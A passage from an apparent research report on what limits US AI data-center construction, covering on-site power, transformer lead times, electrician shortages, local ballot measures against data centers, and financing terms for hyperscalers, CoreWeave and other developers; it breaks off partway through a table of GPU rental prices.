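The DC solar system that Newkirk and colleagues favor therefore remains mostly untested at this scale. The closest working example that Holbrook and colleagues describe is in Sparks, Nevada, where Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials run a data center on 12 megawatts of solar panels and used car batteries. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, but it had the grid as backup.

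### How much on-site power is running

Most on-site power is still on order. Holbrook and colleagues expected on-site power to supply about 3 GW of US data-center IT capacity by the end of 2026. In the same September report, they also describe the 3 GW as already running, so the date is unclear. By comparison, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected the power demand of all US data centers to grow by 21 GW in 2026.

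Firm equipment orders for on-site AI power totaled 75 GW in September, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter. If every site needed as much spare capacity as the one in Shackelford County, these orders would support around 50 GW of IT power, or about 17 times the 3 GW.

Developers had announced more than 100 GW of on-site plants by October, up from about 90 GW in June, according to Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*. Over the same period, operating capacity nearly doubled and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled, which is better evidence of progress than the announcements. The capacity of all US gas plants in development, including those that will supply the grid, rose 50% to 378 GW, according to Martos, in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*.

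On-site power has moved part of the power shortage to turbines. Turbines may well be the binding constraint for a developer that needs large, efficient ones before 2029. But the industry as a whole can use engines and fuel cells, whose makers are expanding quickly. Some of the turbines now for resale come from failed data-center projects, so those developers had secured turbines but lacked something else.

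Developers sometimes lacked the money for an on-site plant. Such a plant makes it harder for a newcomer to find a tenant and a loan, because tenants want a believable opening date. To offer one, the newcomer has to put down deposits on equipment, and it may not be able to afford them without the loan. On-site power therefore probably helps hyperscalers more than newcomers.

Forecasts for 2028 differ on how fast the orders will become working plants. 李, in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects on-site turbines and engines to add about 19 GW between 2026 and 2028, and Bloom's fuel cells another 6 GW. The bank still expects US data centers to be 32 GW short of power, about a third of what they need. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suggest that on-site capacity could pass 40 GW by 2028 and will power well over half of new US data centers from then on. Even the extra 15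 GW in their forecast would cover only about half of the shortfall Morgan Stanley expects.

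## Electrical equipment, skilled labor and permits

A developer that has secured power, from the grid or from its own generators, still needs equipment to bring the electricity to the racks, workers to install it, and permission to build.

### What the equipment does

A *transformer* changes the voltage of electricity. It has two coils of wire around a steel core, and the ratio of their turns determines how much the voltage changes. A four-to-one ratio lowers 138,000 volts to 34,500. Grids use high voltages over long distances because less energy is lost as heat. A *generator step-up transformer* raises the voltage at a power plant, and a substation transformer lowers it near the customer. Smaller *distribution transformers*, often in cabinets on concrete pads beside the building, lower it again for use inside. *Circuit breakers* cut off the current when a fault occurs. *Switchgear* is a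 set of cabinets holding breakers and switches. It divides the power among circuits and lets electricians shut one off for repairs.

The largest transformers weigh up to 400 tons and are about the size of a two-story house, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). Hitachi Energy makes more transformers than any other company. Its competitors in the US market include Siemens Energy, Prolec GE, HD Hyundai Electric and Virginia Transformer. Eaton, Schneider Electric, ABB and Siemens are among the main switchgear makers. The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would supply 80% of large high-voltage US transformers, according to E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*.

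Output grows slowly partly because manufacturers design most large transformers for a particular site. The US power system has more than 80,000 types of transformer, according to a government advisory council cited by Utility Dive, and this variety makes mass production difficult. Some parts also have long lead times, including two years for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's casing (Patel, 2026, *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*).

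Only one American mill makes the special steel used in transformer cores. Manufacturers can ease this bottleneck by importing finished cores from Canada and Mexico, which also avoids the 50% tariff on steel, as Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) explains. Manufacturers told the firm that raw materials and a shortage of technical workers were limiting their expansion.

Manufacturers plan to expand transformer production. Siemens Energy plans to start making large transformers in Charlotte, North Carolina, in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy's $457 million plant in Virginia should open by 2028, according to POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. Hitachi also plans a plant in Mississippi for units of 10 to 160 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equivalent to megawatts) (Walton 2026, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*). A one-gigawatt campus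 would need at least seven 160 MVA units.

### How long buyers wait

In 2026, Morgan Stanley put the average wait at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units, compared with 12 to 16 weeks before the pandemic, according to 龙玥's *摩根士丹利：电力短缺正成为AI的核心瓶颈*. The recent figures match a Wood Mackenzie survey from the second quarter of 2025, so they are probably a year old, but they still look about right for large units. Hitachi Energy's head of North America gave a wait of more than 30 months, or about 130 weeks, in a March 2026 Nikkei Asia article reposted by climateerinvest (2026).

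The pre-pandemic figure is more doubtful. The US Department of Energy (DOE) gives nearly the same wait, two to four months, for distribution transformers, which are much smaller. Morgan Stanley seems to have compared the current wait for large transformers with the earlier wait for small ones, which makes the wait look about nine times as long. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the wait at about 50 weeks in 2021, so it is now closer to two and a half times as long.

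Even that baseline depends on equipment size. Sightline Climate's pre-2020 figure of 24 to 30 months, cited by Tom's Hardware, covers high-power units. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives the same range for the largest units.

| Equipment | Earlier wait | More recent wait |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution transformers | 3–6 months in 2019 (DOE) | 12–30 months in 2023 (DOE); 46 weeks for three-phase pad-mounted units in mid-2025 (Wood Mackenzie) |
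| Power transformers, average | About 50 weeks in 2021 (Wood Mackenzie) | 128 weeks in mid-2025 (Wood Mackenzie) |
| Largest power transformers | 24–30 months before the boom (The Next Web) | 3–5 years (The Next Web) |
| Generator step-up transformers | No comparable figure | 143 weeks in mid-2025 (Wood Mackenzie) |
| Switchgear | No comparable figure | 44 weeks in mid-2025 (Wood Mackenzie) |

Electrical Trader's *Regional Supply Chain Delays for Transformers* gives a lead time of 151 weeks for high-voltage breakers, up from about 75 before 2021. The figure comes from an equipment seller's blog, and sellers benefit when buyers feel rushed.

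Some estimates look shorter. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives only minimums, which are more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. Patrick Tarver, a broker, told POWER Magazine that there is no shortage and that he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. He blames long waits on utilities' lists of approved vendors, which exclude other suppliers. Tarver has an interest in saying so, and his estimate leaves out the design stage. But he could be partly right, since a utility that buys only from three backlogged factories will wait longer than it would if it considered other suppliers.

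### Whether equipment holds back the industry

The strongest recent evidence of a national shortage is a Johns Hopkins University study, *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026). It estimates how much equipment the United States will need by 2030, including replacements for old units, and compares the copper, steel and other material required with the amount likely to be available. If electricity demand grows quickly, the country will be almost 15% short of transformers and 30% short of other equipment, such as converters and backup power systems, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026). If demand grows modestly, the country will have enough transformers but will still be about 16% short of other equipment.

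Yao and Dvorkin estimated transformer supply from the availability of materials because factories rarely publish their capacity, so the study doesn't directly measure how many transformers they can build. In their model, copper runs short first, starting in 2027. But a data center's transformers need only about 280 tons of copper per gigavolt-ampere, which costs a few million dollars. An AI company could easily outbid other copper users, so a shortage of factory space or skilled workers seems more likely to delay a data center.

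AI companies can probably outbid other buyers for finished transformers too. Dvorkin expects manufacturers to serve whoever pays the highest premium, and a small utility will struggle to match a large technology company. Outbidding other buyers helps a data center less if its utility lacks a transformer for the substation that will serve the site.

Prices do show scarcity. Power transformers cost 77% more than in 2019, according to POWER Magazine, and Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that manufacturers' margins on them had quadrupled. Some buyers now pay a premium for production slots before they have chosen a site, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). As with turbines, such purchases make the queue overstate real demand.

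Supply is growing, though. The manufacturer Hubbell says data centers' purchases of electrical equipment have risen 80% since 2025 (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). Higher prices explain some of that increase, but the prices above rose far too slowly to explain most of it.

Data centers mostly use equipment with shorter waits. Generator step-up transformers go to power plants, and Wood Mackenzie expected their shortage to shrink from over 700 units in 2025 to 140 in 2030, as cuts to federal support slowed solar and wind construction. It expected the shortage of three-phase pad-mounted transformers, which data centers buy in large numbers, to grow from about 27,500 units to 43,700. The wait for pad-mounted units rose from 30 to 46 weeks in one quarter of 2025, but a developer that orders them at groundbreaking should still have them before an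 18-month build is finished.

Large transformers, which take two and a half years to arrive, delay a project mainly when the rest of it moves quickly. In Virginia, where a grid connection takes seven years, a developer could wait four years to order one and still have it in time. In Dallas, where a connection takes two and a half years, a late order would delay the site. Some of those connection times probably include the utility's own wait for transformers. Apart from that wait, equipment seems more likely to delay badly planned or unusually fast projects than to limit the whole industry.

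### Skilled labor

The scarcest workers are electricians, along with the pipefitters and heating and cooling technicians who install liquid cooling. Equipment operators and concrete crews work on the site first, followed by steelworkers. Electricians and pipefitters do most of their work after the building has a roof. A shortage of them is expensive because by then the developer has already spent heavily and the servers may be on order.

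CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* estimates that AI will require about 140,000 skilled workers beyond current capacity by 2030 if it changes the economy as much as electricity and steel did in the late nineteenth century. The estimate falls to just over 100,000 if AI spreads more like the personal computer, and to about 63,000 if investment follows the dot-com boom and bust.

CSIS calculates labor from the amount of new capacity:

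labor = 5 person-years per megawatt of data center + 6 per megawatt of power plant + 0.05 per megawatt of transmission

In the high scenario, the country adds 50 GW. At 11 person-years per megawatt, building the data centers and power plants would take 550,000 person-years, or 110,000 workers for five years. That is close to the CSIS figure of 140,000 if the work peaks late in the decade. More than half of the labor is for power plants, so the 140,000 are not all data-center workers.

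CSIS's 50 GW projection is open to question. CSIS first projected 80 GW, then lowered the figure to 50 GW because AI chips run at only about 60% of their potential on average, which it reasoned makes computing more expensive and slows investment. But a data hall needs the same wiring whether its chips are busy or idle, and announced US capacity is already far above 50 GW.

Training is slow because electricians and pipefitters usually serve four- to five-year apprenticeships. CSIS thinks the shortage of instructors may be the tightest limit on training more of them. Experienced data-center electricians can earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year, while instructors often earn $50,000 to $70,000. Higher wages on building sites attract apprentices but also draw away the people who could teach them. Still, apprentices spend most of their time on the job, so a larger intake adds some labor long before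 anyone graduates.

Retirements make the problem worse, but it is unclear by how much. EnergyNow (2026) reports a projection that 41% of construction workers will retire by 2031. That seems too high, because the same article says fewer than one in five electricians is 55 or older. Fortune (2026) reports that about 20,000 electricians retire each year and that the country needs more than 300,000 new ones over the next decade. Morgan Stanley describes 300,000 as a shortage, which is a much stronger claim, since new apprentices will meet part of the need.

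Wages are rising where data centers cluster. Data-center construction pays up to 30% more than other construction, according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank. In Northern Virginia, fully qualified electricians earn about $59.50 an hour, or up to $200,000 a year with overtime, according to CNBC figures cited by hrimtech. The higher pay is a sign that workers are scarce locally, although some of it compensates for travel and long hours.

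### Higher wages and factory-built modules

AI companies can afford to pay much more. CSIS estimates that each megawatt of AI data center takes 1,800 hours of electricians' work. At the Northern Virginia wage, that comes to:

1,000 megawatts × 1,800 hours × $59.50 = $107 million per gigawatt

Doubling electricians' pay would add about 0.2% to the $47.3 billion cost of a gigawatt of capacity. If the racks were already on site, avoiding a week's delay would justify that expense, because idle racks lose about $450 million in value a month.

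Higher pay mostly moves electricians from other work at first, but the industry can attract far more electricians than it can find spare memory chips. At the CSIS rate, the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expected US data centers to add in 2026 would take about 19,000 electricians working for a year. The US government expects about 81,000 openings for electricians each year across the economy. The AI industry can therefore probably find enough electricians nationally, by drawing them away from work on homes, factories and perhaps the grid.

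The whole construction industry was short about 439,000 workers in November 2025, most of them in skilled jobs, according to ITIF. At five person-years per megawatt, building 21 GW of data centers would take about 105,000 workers of all trades for a year, so AI companies will probably have to offer higher pay to draw many of them from other projects.

A local labor shortage can delay a site even if the country has enough workers. A gigawatt campus in a rural county may need several thousand workers at once, far more than live nearby. Another campus an hour away may be recruiting the same people. CSIS expects specialized workers to move over time but warns of local delays in the short run. ThinkSet (2026), a consultancy's magazine, says such shortages are already delaying projects and causing contract disputes.

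Factory-built modules can reduce the number of electricians needed on site. A manufacturer mounts switchgear, batteries and controls in a steel enclosure, or pumps and pipes on a frame, then tests the unit and ships it. Electricians at the site mainly connect it. The factory can build modules while crews are still pouring foundations, and it can train workers for one repeated task without giving them all a full apprenticeship. If modules moved a third of the electrical work off site, a gigawatt would need about 600 electricians on site for a year instead of 900.

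Modules help much less with the equipment shortage, because they contain the same breakers and transformers. They also require the developer to settle the design early, which is risky when each generation of chips needs more power and cooling per rack. They are probably most useful to a company that builds the same hall many times.

### Permits and local opposition

Money is less effective at getting local consent. If a county refuses to rezone a site, that developer can't build there. A *moratorium* temporarily stops new approvals, usually while officials write new rules. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists several kinds of ballot measures: bans, limits on megawatts, votes on rezoning a particular site, requirements for voter approval, and advisory questions. A vote on rezoning can be especially disruptive because it may overturn an approval after the developer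 has bought land and begun looking for a loan.

In November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 went against the industry, according to *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026). Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that only one town voted in favor. Voters were concerned about energy bills, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026).

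Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, and the 41 places are a tiny fraction of US counties and towns, so the lopsided result doesn't show that almost every town would refuse a data center. A developer that loses one site can also look for another.

Moving a project sets it back if the first site had a grid connection, because the developer may have to start at the back of another utility's queue. Local opposition can therefore make the power shortage worse, even in a state with plenty of land. It also does more harm to a newcomer whose only project has lost its zoning than to a hyperscaler, which can shift work to another campus.

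The votes should have little effect on how much capacity opens in 2027. Construction takes more than two years on average, so most projects due that year were already being built by November. The votes are more likely to affect sites that still need zoning approval, few of which could have opened before 2029. Some developers will lose time sooner, by moving or by negotiating with towns that have not yet voted.

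State governments could have a much larger effect. Fourteen state legislatures were considering some form of moratorium in 2026, according to Morgan Stanley. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for one until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. ERCOT's pause during the audit has already shown that the state can stop large sites from receiving power. If Texas stopped approving new sites, developers could not easily replace them elsewhere, because many other markets have longer waits for a grid connection. Local consent would then limit the whole industry, and developers could not solve the problem with higher wages or factory-built modules.

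## Financing

A developer that has power, equipment, workers and permits must still pay for the data center long before it earns any rent. At Bernstein's figure of $47.3 billion per gigawatt, very few companies can pay with their own cash.

### Where the money comes from

Hyperscalers rely mainly on operating cash flow, the cash their existing businesses bring in after running costs, but they now also borrow heavily. In August 2026, The Next Web's *AI’s power crunch is sending data-centre builders to the banks* put the four largest cloud companies' AI spending for 2026 at about $725 billion. *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (董, 2026) cites a similar estimate from the technology publication The Information of about $700 billion in capital spending for 2026 and roughly the same for several years afterward.

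Much of the borrowing is through *corporate bonds*, loans that investors can trade. The whole company promises to repay them, so buyers don't need to study any particular data center. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from *investment-grade* companies, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default.

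If all $305 billion went toward the $725 billion of spending, it would cover about 42%, and the other $420 billion would have to come from elsewhere, mostly operating cash flow. The true share from cash flow is probably higher, because some bonds replace old debt and the Bank may count more than four companies. 董 gives only about $160 billion of hyperscaler bonds by early October, which also suggests that the Bank uses a broader definition.

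Hyperscalers pay slightly more to borrow than they used to. The extra yield investors demand on their bonds rose by about 0.25 percentage points in 2026, compared with 0.04 points for investment-grade companies in general. On $305 billion of debt, that adds about $760 million a year in interest, or 0.1% of annual AI spending.

The Bank of England also estimates that hyperscalers' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. That figure includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. This warning is about what happens if AI companies disappoint their lenders. Hyperscalers more than doubled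 their bond sales, so it is not evidence that they have run out of credit.

Smaller companies usually need a *project loan*. The developer sets up a separate company that owns one site and borrows against the rent. If the project fails, the lenders can take the site and the lease, but usually not the developer's other assets. Banks often arrange such a loan and then sell most of it to other lenders so they can lend again. The separate company can also sell bonds. Most of these are *high-yield* bonds, which rating agencies consider risky. Companies had sold about $55 billion of high-yield bonds for AI by early October.

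*Private credit* funds lend money directly, without a bank or a public bond sale. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted an analyst at the ratings agency Moody's saying the funds were constantly raising capital that "has to go somewhere." An S&P analyst was more cautious because AI data centers have no track record to help predict their cash flows. Private lenders can accept unusual terms, such as letting a borrower add interest to its debt instead of paying it in cash.

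AI cloud companies also borrow against their chips. Suppose a company borrows $80 million against $100 million of accelerators that lose a sixth of their original value each year. After two years the chips are worth $67 million, so they no longer cover the loan unless the company has repaid at least $13 million. Chip loans therefore must be repaid faster than loans on buildings. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave told The Information that old Nvidia chips still earn strong returns well beyond their expected life. If he is right, such loans are safer than the example suggests, though CoreWeave benefits when lenders believe him.

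### How a lender decides

In September 2026, affiliates of the investment firm Blue Owl sold $1.1 billion of five-year bonds for a data center near Richmond, Virginia, according to *AI算力融资正被重新定价* (赵, 2026). Headlines tied the bonds to CoreWeave, which is the data center's tenant, not the borrower.

A lender begins with the rent. CoreWeave has leased all 76 megawatts of IT capacity for 15 years, for a total of $2.94 billion. At an interest rate of 9.25%, the yearly amounts are:

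average rent = $2.94 billion ÷ 15 = $196 million

interest = $1.1 billion × 9.25% = $102 million

The rent would cover the interest about 1.9 times, before the owner's other costs.

The lender then asks when the rent will start and what could delay it. The Richmond site should open in 2027 or 2028. A careful lender checks the power agreement, the permits, the equipment orders and the developer's record, and reads the lease to see whether the tenant can leave if the building is late.

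The owner must also repay the original $1.1 billion in bonds when they mature in 2031. If the site opens at the start of 2028, the owner will collect about $725 million in rent by then. Five years of interest will take $509 million of that, leaving at most $216 million. The owner will therefore have to borrow again to repay most of the bonds, on whatever terms lenders then offer. Fortune (2025) warned during the lending boom of late 2025 that credit could be scarcer by the time such projects needed to refinance.

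Finally, the lender considers what happens if the tenant stops paying. S&P rated the Richmond bonds three levels below investment grade, citing their dependence on a single risky tenant as a key reason. Investors demanded about 2.7 percentage points more than the average for bonds with the same rating, or roughly $30 million a year. 赵 gives 9.25% as both the coupon (the interest paid on face value) and the yield (the investor's return), but the two must differ because the bonds sold for 98.5% of face value. A 9.25% coupon at that price would yield about 9.6%.

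### Why the tenant matters more than the building

A bank that repossesses an ordinary warehouse can usually find another tenant. An AI data hall has few uses other than AI, and it may be in a remote county that the developer chose for its gas pipeline. AI tenants are also most likely to default when demand for computing is weak, which is when a replacement would be hardest to find.

CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner building a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at around the same time as the Richmond deal and at the same price, 98.5% of face value. Its coupon was 7.875%, almost 1.4 percentage points lower than Richmond's. Much of that gap is probably because Meta is investment-grade and CoreWeave is not, although the two projects differ in other ways.

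Robbins told The Information that capital markets "will always have money" to build for investment-grade customers. CleanSpark got its money, but The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports that it had to make big concessions, which according to 董 included repaying part of the debt in installments. Meta's credit protects the lender once the building is open, but a first-time builder could still finish late.

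The building still has some value to lenders. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% in June 2026 for a site leased to CoreWeave. CoreWeave's own bonds from that month yielded 9.675%. Both sets of lenders depend on CoreWeave's ability to pay, but Applied Digital's loan is also backed by a particular site and its rent.

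Investors have since become much more worried about CoreWeave. The yield on its June bonds reached about 15% in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The average yield for risky companies was 8.41%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). By November 6, its 2032 bond yielded more than 16%, according to CNBC, as cited in Owen's *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (2026).

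These higher rates indicate roughly what CoreWeave would have to offer on new bonds. It doesn't pay them on bonds it has already sold. The table shows the annual revenue a one-gigawatt data center would need to break even if its owner borrowed the full $47.3 billion. It adds interest to Bernstein's figures for depreciation and electricity, and leaves out staff and maintenance costs.

| Interest rate | Interest, billion dollars a year | Revenue needed, billion dollars a year |
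|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3.3 | 12.5 |
| 9.25% | 4.4 | 13.6 |
| 12% | 5.7 | 14.9 |
| 16% | 7.6 | 16.8 |

An owner borrowing at 16% needs about a third more revenue than one borrowing at 7%. Few would borrow the whole amount at 16%, because loans secured by a lease or by chips cost less. Still, expensive credit can make a sound project unprofitable.

### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

A supplier with strong credit can guarantee the obligations of a customer with weaker credit. On August 17, 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced credit support for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, which SoftBank owns, will build the campus, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. Nvidia's filing with US regulators caps its total payments at $105 billion, according to The State of AI. Earlier reports had put the guarantee at about $250 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

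Nvidia's guarantee mainly protects the value of the site, though many accounts describe it as a guarantee of OpenAI's rent. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains from the filing that Nvidia owes nothing unless OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must then try to rent the site to someone else at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell it. If Nvidia had guaranteed a value of $20 billion for part of the campus and SB Energy could sell it for only $12 billion, Nvidia would pay the $8 billion difference, and OpenAI would owe Nvidia that amount. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) adds that, according to Nvidia, the guarantee also covers part of the lease and power payments.

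The guarantee covers the first 4.25 GW of IT power, so the cap is about $24.7 billion per gigawatt. Based on Bernstein's figures, the land, the building and its equipment would cost $18–21 billion per gigawatt, and SemiAnalysis estimates that an on-site power plant would cost about $5 billion per gigawatt. The cap is close to the cost of the whole site without its chips, so lenders to SB Energy would be relying heavily on Nvidia's credit.

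Nvidia has a good reason to take this risk because it will be the only supplier of AI chips for that part of the campus. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says this could bring in as much as $200 billion. Nvidia is also planning ventures with six financial companies to raise over $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure, but says these still depend on final agreements.

Under the bypass test, such help suggests that some of Nvidia's customers could not borrow enough on good terms on their own. But the Ohio deal also gives Nvidia's chips a place to run, and its announcement emphasizes land, power and buildings, so it is evidence that both credit and powered sites are scarce. SB Energy had not settled how to finance the campus when Nvidia announced the guarantee, and the first 800 megawatts are not due until 2028.

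### How a late building becomes a financial problem

Developers owe interest once they borrow but usually collect no rent until the data hall opens. They normally set aside some of the borrowed money to pay interest during construction, but a long delay can use it up. At the Richmond site, each month of delay would cost about $8.5 million in interest and postpone about $16 million in rent.

Delay costs far more if the chips have already arrived. Each month, a company that had borrowed the full cost of a gigawatt at 9.25% would owe about $365 million in interest, and its idle racks would lose about $450 million in value. AI companies hold nearly $350 billion of assets not yet in service, according to *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* (卜, 2026), an account of Bryant's column. That would pay for about 7 GW at Bernstein's price. Some of these assets are ordinary construction running on schedule, so the figure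 doesn't measure delay, but all of them tie up money without earning anything.

Anthropic may be able to end its $44.6 billion contract with Nscale if deliveries are late. The contract provides "only limited relief in the event of supply-chain delays," according to share-sale documents that Bryant quotes. Losing the contract would be worse for Nscale than a delay, because it would lose the revenue it had counted on to repay its lenders.

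If computing is scarce, Anthropic would have trouble finding the same capacity elsewhere and would probably prefer to wait. But if rents have fallen, it could leave for a cheaper supplier or demand a discount. Anthropic's right to leave is therefore most dangerous to Nscale when a replacement tenant would pay less. Lenders have to consider this risk before construction starts, so the clause can make Nscale's borrowing more expensive even if Anthropic never uses it.

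Other contracts protect the landlord better. Oracle, for example, apparently cannot get out of its lease on a delayed site in New Mexico even if the power never arrives. But a banker cited by 董 expected the dispute there to make some banks ask for stricter terms on other projects.

Money problems can also cause physical delays. The Next Web reports that data-center builders have been seeking billions of dollars in bank commitments to secure electricity. Newcomers have the same difficulty with these commitments as with deposits for on-site power plants.

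### Whether money is the next bottleneck

*The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, Semafor, October 15, 2026) cites growing "fear and exasperation" among the lenders behind the boom. If Hoffman is right, projects that already have sites, power, chips and willing tenants should start to fail because they cannot borrow on ordinary terms.

Bloomberg's *AI Data Center Boom Sparks Fears of Glut Amid Lending Frenzy* (December 2025) described a borrower seeking a loan worth 150% of a project's construction cost. By October 2026, however, a data-center executive told the *Financial Times* that it was "much harder today to finance a data centre," according to Parekh's *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026).

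Parekh also reports that worldwide AI debt sales fell by 80%, from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. Part of that drop may be chance, because a few huge deals can dominate a month. One package for two Oracle projects came to $38 billion. The outcomes of individual deals are more informative:

| Borrower | Date in 2026 | Tenant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital | June | CoreWeave | Raised $1.59 billion at 7%, down from 10% in November 2025 |
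| Zenith Arc | August | Jane Street, a trading firm | Sold bonds at 99.5% of face value |
| CleanSpark | Around September | Meta | Raised $2.3 billion at a discount and agreed to repay in installments |
| Blue Owl affiliates | September | CoreWeave | Raised $1.1 billion at 9.25% |
| QTS | November | Not reported | Cut its target from about $800 million to $300 million |

Through early October, lenders were mostly charging more. All four high-yield data-center bonds sold since July went for less than face value, compared with three of the previous ten, according to Morgan Stanley figures that 董 cites. Three large banks had also become more selective about data-center loans. But no major deal had been withdrawn, and one bond investor said many companies cared more about opening quickly than about borrowing costs.

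In November, Reuters reported that some banks were reluctant to finance more AI projects, even with guarantees from leading technology companies (*Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff*, 2026). The same banks had been eager to lend a few weeks earlier, but a sharp fall in technology shares and the midterm elections had made them more nervous. Banks have also been selling loans tied to data centers and chips to reduce their exposure, according to Techkoll's *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*.

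QTS, a data-center company backed by the investment firm Blackstone, is the clearest case of a deal that shrank. Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says some investors wanted a higher return, while others could not buy much more because QTS had already borrowed from the same market several times. QTS chose to borrow less, but it could probably have raised more at a higher rate. The deal is therefore weak evidence that QTS ran out of credit, and there is no report that it stopped building anything as a result.

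The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026) mentions that AI cloud companies have shelved bond sales. Confirmed cases would support Hoffman's claim better than any of the deals in the table, but the article is an AI-assisted digest of other reporting and a poor source for something so important. In the better-documented deals, lenders charged more and, in one case, the borrower borrowed less.

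Expensive credit also doesn't necessarily mean that capital is scarce, because lenders with plenty of money may charge more when they worry about construction delays or AI revenue. The November reports contain some evidence of a real limit on lending, since certain investors already held too much QTS debt and banks hesitated even over guaranteed loans. Hyperscalers' heavy borrowing may be using up money that would otherwise go to smaller developers. But CoreWeave's 16% yield is about twice what the average risky company paid in October, and most of that difference probably reflects doubts about CoreWeave.

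### Which companies are short of money

Morgan Stanley expects the four biggest hyperscalers to keep to their investment plans despite higher borrowing costs, while companies with weaker credit may have to cut back, according to EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (2026). The Irish Times' *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) describes a widening financial divide even among the biggest AI spenders. Another year of cheap credit would probably add little to the capacity Microsoft can already afford.

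Developers with investment-grade tenants can usually still borrow, though it is expensive. Capital is much more likely to limit an AI cloud company that already has heavy debts, or a newcomer with land but no tenant. CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June, so higher rates will raise its interest costs both when it borrows to expand and when it refinances old loans.

A company's lack of credit reduces total computing capacity only if nobody else uses its site and chips. A hyperscaler might want to buy a stalled project that has a grid connection. It would be less interested in a rural site without power, but that site would not have delivered computing soon anyway. The industry would lose the most capacity if many well-prepared projects lost access to credit at once, because companies other than hyperscalers will hold about 70% of US capacity in 2035, according to BloombergNEF's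 forecast.

Tighter lending in late 2026 should have little effect on data centers due in 2027, most of which already have financing. If it lasts, it could reduce the capacity that opens in 2028 and later. But credit can recover much faster than a turbine factory can expand. The rate on bonds for CoreWeave's landlords fell from 10% to 7% in about seven months, then rose above 9% over the next three.

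## Demand and uncertain AI revenue

CoreWeave's 16% bond yield mostly reflects doubt about whether its customers will still be paying for computing when the bonds fall due. People use the word "demand" both for this future spending and for how much computing customers want now.

*Present demand* is the computing that customers would use today at today's prices. *Expected revenue* is what a data center is forecast to earn over its life. Suppose accelerators rent for $9 an hour and have a waiting list, while a new data center needs an average of $6 an hour for six years to repay its cost. If the developer's board expects rents to fall to $4 soon after the data center opens, the developer won't build, however long the waiting list is. Expected revenue can therefore limit construction even when present demand exceeds supply, because boards and lenders act on the forecast.

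### Rental prices since 2023

Present demand is easier to check, because thousands of companies rent accelerators by the hour. The longest price record is for Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. The table's figures come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite index averages prices from many kinds of sellers, and the contract column shows the middle half of one-year rental prices.

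| Period | Composite index, dollars per GPU-hour | One-year contract, dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |

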